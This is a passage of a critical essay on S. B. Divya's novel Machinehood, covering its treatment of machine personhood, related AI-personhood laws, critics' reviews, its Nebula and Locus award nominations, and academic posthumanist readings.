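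Divya makes the same kind of distinction, perhaps without intending to, when she talks about pets. On the podcast Embedded, she compared people's attachment to their robots with their attachment to animals, which have personalities and which nobody considers interchangeable. She added that attachment might lead people to repair and reuse devices, which would reduce electronic waste. The Machinehood also compares machines with pets, but to argue that nobody should own either. Most people who love a dog see no conflict between loving it and owning it, and nothing Divya said on the podcast suggests that she does.

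She is also more patient than the Machinehood, which gives the whole world one week to change. She told Open that manifestos can easily influence thought, but that people struggle to change their behaviour quickly when their livelihoods depend on it.

Divya leans towards judging a machine's sentience by its behaviour. She asked Cosmic Log at what point something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, "even if it wasn't born from a duck." By that standard, Mojo's affection for the boy would be some evidence of sentience, provided the video was real.

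### Who speaks for the machines

*Machinehood* is about the independence of machines but gives them very little to say. The Chicago Review of Books regrets the lack of any noteworthy robot or AI character and points to Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* and Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, which share the novel's concerns and let the AI speak. Divya told Cosmic Log that she sees her novel as a prequel to *Autonomous*, set about fifty years earlier, when robots are less advanced. That may explain why the vendor-bot has no opinion about its legal status, but not why Por Qué, whom Welga eventually calls a friend, gets so little chance to say what she would want. The fourth article has the same problem, since a court could appoint a representative for the vendor-bot, but the representative would have to guess at its wishes.

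Ong objects that Divya keeps the dualism her characters condemn. Ao Tara denounces thinking in pairs, yet Ong finds it throughout the book, including in its rivalries between great powers. Ong grants that Divya may want to show that nobody can fully escape it. The manifesto's last line is also plainly dualistic, since it offers only a choice between joining the group and extinction.

The dakinis are the novel's best reply to both complaints. When Dakini says "we," she is supposedly speaking as a human, an AI and a bot, with no division between them. But the two dakinis whose earlier lives the reader knows, Ao Tara and Welga, both began as humans and kept their memories. The AI in the shared body never disagrees with its human partner in any speech that critics quote, so the reader can't tell what it contributes. The dakinis show that a person can incorporate a machine and remain a person,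 but they reveal much less about whether a machine that has never joined with a human is already a person.

### Personhood in current law

Some American legislators have moved in the opposite direction from the manifesto. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence. Both laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, which rules out the environmental precedent that the Machinehood relies on. In 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 proposed declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from legal personhood. Companies have been more willing to address machines' welfare than their legal status. In August 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that matters.

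## Reviews, awards and scholarship

Critics mostly admired the world Divya built and had more doubts about the thriller she set in it. In a starred review quoted on Divya's website, Publishers Weekly praised the worldbuilding and characters and predicted that readers would be "blown away." Fran Wilde, reviewing the novel for NPR, found its future "disconcertingly logical" and placed the book beside the work of William Gibson and Isaac Asimov. Wolfe thought that none of the individual technologies was particularly new, but that the economy was sharply imagined and convincing in its details.

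The Chicago Review of Books critic, the harshest of the group, also found life under a total gig economy fairly plausible and thought Chennai had a real sense of place. But the critic thought the rest of the world was under-described for such a wordy book, and that Divya barely sketched its robots and space stations.

Several reviewers complained that the characters explain too much, though they disagreed about where. The Chicago critic objected to the first third, where conversations stop for awkward lectures. Mond thought the first half handled exposition very well because Divya lets readers work out her invented words for themselves. He objected to later passages in which Welga and Nithya explain the plot to themselves and others, and he guessed the villain long before Welga did. Ong found that rhetorical questions and explanatory dialogue often clogged the story.

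Reviewers responded better to Nithya than to Welga. Mond credited Nithya with some of the novel's boldest moments, since she risks her career to expose the dangers of the pills, and Wolfe thought her family chapters balanced the action well. Ong liked Welga when she was privately struggling with her illness, but found her as flat as a character from the television thriller *Homeland* when she was a patriotic soldier. Wilde valued the rare chance to read about the emotional lives of women in technology, and wanted to see more of Josephine Lee's, whom readers know through journals and documents.

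### Whether the novel is a dystopia

Mond recommends the novel as a rare near-future story that isn't a dystopia. He reasons that no totalitarian regime has taken advantage of the damaged climate or the constant filming, and that democracy still works in the United States and India, where most of the story takes place.

Divya agrees with him for a different reason. She told Embedded that a realistic dystopia is almost a contradiction, because a dystopia has to push things to an extreme. She added that plenty of people in the novel lead reasonably happy lives, and that she wanted to avoid both a shiny future and a grimy one. The reviewer at Hugo Book Club Blog also calls the setting "not entirely dystopian," since automatic kitchens, easy travel and medical printers have raised living standards, even though pills and insecure work do harm.

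John Clute, in his SF Encyclopedia entry, simply calls the setting dystopian. Bhatia's view, in Strange Horizons, falls somewhere between Clute's and Mond's. He describes a series of "micro-dystopias" rather than a single centre of tyranny, and says that together they make the world unappealing for most people who live in it.

Bhatia's term fits the book best. Mond shows only that no government in India or the United States oppresses the characters, and a person who is free to vote can still have to take a harmful pill to keep a job. The happiness of Divya's characters doesn't settle the question either, since most citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are content and few readers doubt that it is a dystopia. Divya also told the podcast that people would accept the novel's way of life, judging by what they already accept. That may be true, but her characters have little chance to refuse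 it.

The Chicago critic is more concerned with what the characters notice than with the label, and would find the novel less troubling if it were more openly dystopian, or if Divya at least made clear what her characters want to change. The critic closes by citing Ray Bradbury's remark that he wrote *Fahrenheit 451* to prevent a future, not to predict one, and worries that it may be too late to prevent the one Divya describes. The main objection in the review is that Divya refuses to sort her inventions into good and bad, which other reviewers regard as nuance.

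### The caliphate, the soldier and the protesters

The same critic's sharpest objections are political and go beyond the missing unions and welfare. The critic objects that the heroine is an American whose big dream is to persuade her cowardly superiors to invade an Islamic country in North Africa. The critic adds that the novel treats that country as a bogeyman for most of its length and never names its caliph.

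Ong thinks Divya uses this material to play on readers' Islamophobia and belief in American exceptionalism. In Ong's view, much of the story relies on these prejudices, so heavily that the opening acts resemble a strange Tom Clancy thriller. Readers who share Washington's suspicions later have to revise them because, as the Chicago critic concedes, Divya eventually presents both the caliphate and the Machinehood more sympathetically. Wilde seems to read the novel similarly, since she lists political and military decisions based on old assumptions among its subjects. Mond also counts the caliphate among those who fear an AI uprising, which makes it an unlikely sponsor of a machine rights group, even if its caliph approves of modified bodies.

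This defence is only partly convincing, because a plot that corrects a prejudice needs to put something in its place. Ong still complains that readers never meet the caliphate, and Mond says they get only glimpses of life there. The correction therefore seems less developed than the earlier threat.

The Chicago critic also sees "big cop energy" in the novel. Its "protestors" set bombs, fire real guns and send out murderous robots, which makes the shields look justified. Writing after a year in which American police had used aggressive, militarised tactics against peaceful demonstrators, the critic found this change in the word's meaning troubling. The novel also seems to assume that universal cameras end crime and that gangs will roam as soon as the cameras fail.

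Ong, by contrast, thinks Divya perfectly captures the "exfactors", thrill-seekers who want to raise their profiles and profits. That reading fits Bhatia's point that protest is for sale and explains why people in the novel fight for the cameras. But it doesn't resolve the worry that readers see so little of any other kind of protest.

The Hugo Book Club Blog reviewer liked the politics much more and suggested the novel for the Prometheus Award, which honours libertarian science fiction. The reviewer cited volunteer clubs that build rockets, micro-auctions that allocate health care, and pills that hobbyists design and people print at home. The Chicago critic saw "neoliberal assumptions" in the same world. Both readings could be right, since Divya shows markets and amateurs doing the work of governments and rarely says whether they do it well.

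### The antagonist and the ending

Critics were kinder to Welga's opponent than to Welga. Mond enjoyed the last third of the book partly for the villain's motives, which he called nuanced, if misguided. Wilde described Lee as "a very messy answer" to the mystery and saw in her the personal toll of the lofty goals that futurists and technologists often hold. Bhatia found the Machinehood's central idea powerful but wasn't always convinced by some characters' neo-Buddhist interpretation of it.

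Wolfe considered the conclusion suspenseful and ingenious, "if a bit idealistic" given how many problems Divya had raised by then, but added that people might need more idealism these days. Divya's website quotes his sentence only as far as "ingenious". Ong was more sceptical of the book's hope and suggested that its biggest fiction might be humanity's ability to accept the need for change.

The Hugo Book Club Blog reviewer admires the novel for leaving open whether the terrorism is justified, but this is harder to reconcile with a hopeful ending than it seems. Even the Chicago critic sees the possibility of a brighter future in the last pages. If several murders and a worldwide blackout bring about that future, the plot implies that violence helped, whether or not any character says so.

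### The Nebula and Locus awards

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, or SFWA (2022), announced the finalists for the 57th Nebula Awards on 8 March 2022. The awards were for work published in 2021, and Locus' *2021 Nebula Awards Ballot* lists five titles for best novel:

- *The Unbroken*, C. L. Clark
- *A Master of Djinn*, P. Djèlí Clark
- *Machinehood*, S. B. Divya
- *A Desolation Called Peace*, Arkady Martine
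- *Plague Birds*, Jason Sanford

The association's members chose *A Master of Djinn*, and SFWA announced the result on 21 May.

Divya told Embedded that she took the call about her Nebula nomination in a parked car after dropping her daughter at ballet. *Runtime* had also been a Nebula finalist, and she was teaching a science lab when that call came. Divya (2022), in *Nebula and Hugo Awards Finalist*, wrote that she was proud to be the first South Asian on "this particular ballot," meaning the one for best novel. Akhtar and colleagues make the broader claim that she was the first South Asian author nominated for the Nebula Award. The Hugo nominations in her post were for Escape Pod and for her editing with Mur Lafferty, not for the novel.

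Locus (2022) announced its award winners on 25 June. *A Master of Djinn* won again, this time for best first novel, and *Machinehood* was among the ten finalists. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2022* page puts Divya's book sixth in a numbered list, presumably in order of votes. *Machinehood* was not a finalist for Locus's general science fiction novel award, which Martine won.

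### Scholarly readings

Academic critics have written more about bodies and identity than about wages or law. They mostly work within posthumanism, which rejects the idea that humans are separate from and superior to animals and machines.

Akhtar and colleagues, at the University of Kashmir, study motherhood in the novel. They combine Haraway's idea of the cyborg with the scholar Anne Balsamo's observation that culture often portrays female cyborgs as emotional, sexual and naturally maternal. They see a mother's care in Welga, who checks her family's video feeds before missions, and in Ao Tara, who gives herself up to rescue her daughter. They also see it in Nithya, who uses parental controls to check what Carma is watching in her virtual-reality goggles.

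Ao Tara is their best example, because her feelings as a mother change the course of the plot. But she may also weaken their argument that cyborg mothers in the novel challenge traditional ideas of femininity, since a leader who gives up her freedom for her child fits Balsamo's stereotype rather well. They admit that these characters become a cliché that both subverts and reinforces ideas about gender and race, but they don't develop the point.

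Nithya is harder to classify as a cyborg. Akhtar and colleagues concede that she isn't strictly one and rely on Haraway's claim that everyone already is. But that claim makes her husband a cyborg too, so the word no longer says anything specific about women. Their conclusion, in which people and machines live together happily, is also hard to reconcile with their description of Welga's and Nithya's lives as "dystopic."

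Akhtar and colleagues are more persuasive about the abortion. The Chicago critic complained that Divya turns a basic injustice into a story about a couple's reconciliation. Akhtar and colleagues grant that Divya never names the injustice, but they see it in Nithya's actions and in her envy of Welga's sterilisation.

Johny, a researcher at Christ University in Bengaluru, treats the novel as proof that Indian science fiction is optimistic about a posthuman future. The paper's main image for humans, machines and nature is a Borromean knot, three linked rings that all separate if one is removed. Johny finds humans and machines joined in Welga's friendship with Por Qué, and finds nature in the greenhouses of Eko-Yi, the moss floors of government buildings and the apple tree that Welga's father looks after. Johny also sees some good in the cameras, because they let Welga and her family watch over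 one another. The paper blames capitalism for the harm in the novel and largely absolves the technology.

Johny's optimistic reading depends on saying little about the people the Machinehood kills. Johny contrasts the novel with the dark future of the *Terminator* films, but Divya pitched it to Embedded as *Terminator* meets *The Hunt for Red October*, with an all-female cast and more realistic AI.

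One novel is also weak evidence for a whole national literature, especially when its author has lived in America since she was five. Johny relies on the science writer Bal Phondke's view that Indian science fiction gets its character from culture, not geography, and points to Nithya's help for a family hurt by the terrorism. Defining the genre by culture is reasonable, but Wolfe noticed a casual racism in the same setting that reminded him of caste.

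Haraway preferred the cyborg to the goddess, and Divya's dakinis are a little of both. Hussain and colleagues concentrate on the dakinis. They argue that becoming a cyborg brings tactical advantages but may erase a person's gender and flesh, and that such bodies also serve capitalist interests. They favour changes that keep a person's identity rooted in the body. Their concern fits Lee's uncle and his mech-suit better than it fits Ao Tara, who is agender and presumably wouldn't mind the loss of gender.

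Javed and colleagues apply N. Katherine Hayles's posthumanism to biohacking and AI in the novel. They read the novel as a warning that unchecked technological progress disorients and displaces people, but they also see a future in which humans coexist with their inventions by redefining themselves. Johny shares a similar hope but disagrees with them about who or what is to blame. The manifesto better supports Johny's view, since the Machinehood accuses an oligarchy and wants to free the machines.

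### Use in work on AI ethics and rights

There is little sign that philosophers, lawyers or AI researchers have used the novel in debates about machine rights. Javed and colleagues say their findings offer insights to practitioners and educators, but they are literary critics recommending the book to other fields. Scholars discussed Divya, along with the writers Samit Basu and Tanuj Solanki, at a conference on AI narratives in India on 11 and 12 March 2021, about a week after the novel came out. Ahmedabad University held the conference jointly with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Their subject was how fiction portrays AI rather than legal personhood.

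The best-known endorsement from the technology world comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in a promotional quotation on Divya's website. He praises the novel, from its opening manifesto to its inventions, and calls its future inspiring and believable. He doesn't say whether machines should have the rights demanded in the manifesto.
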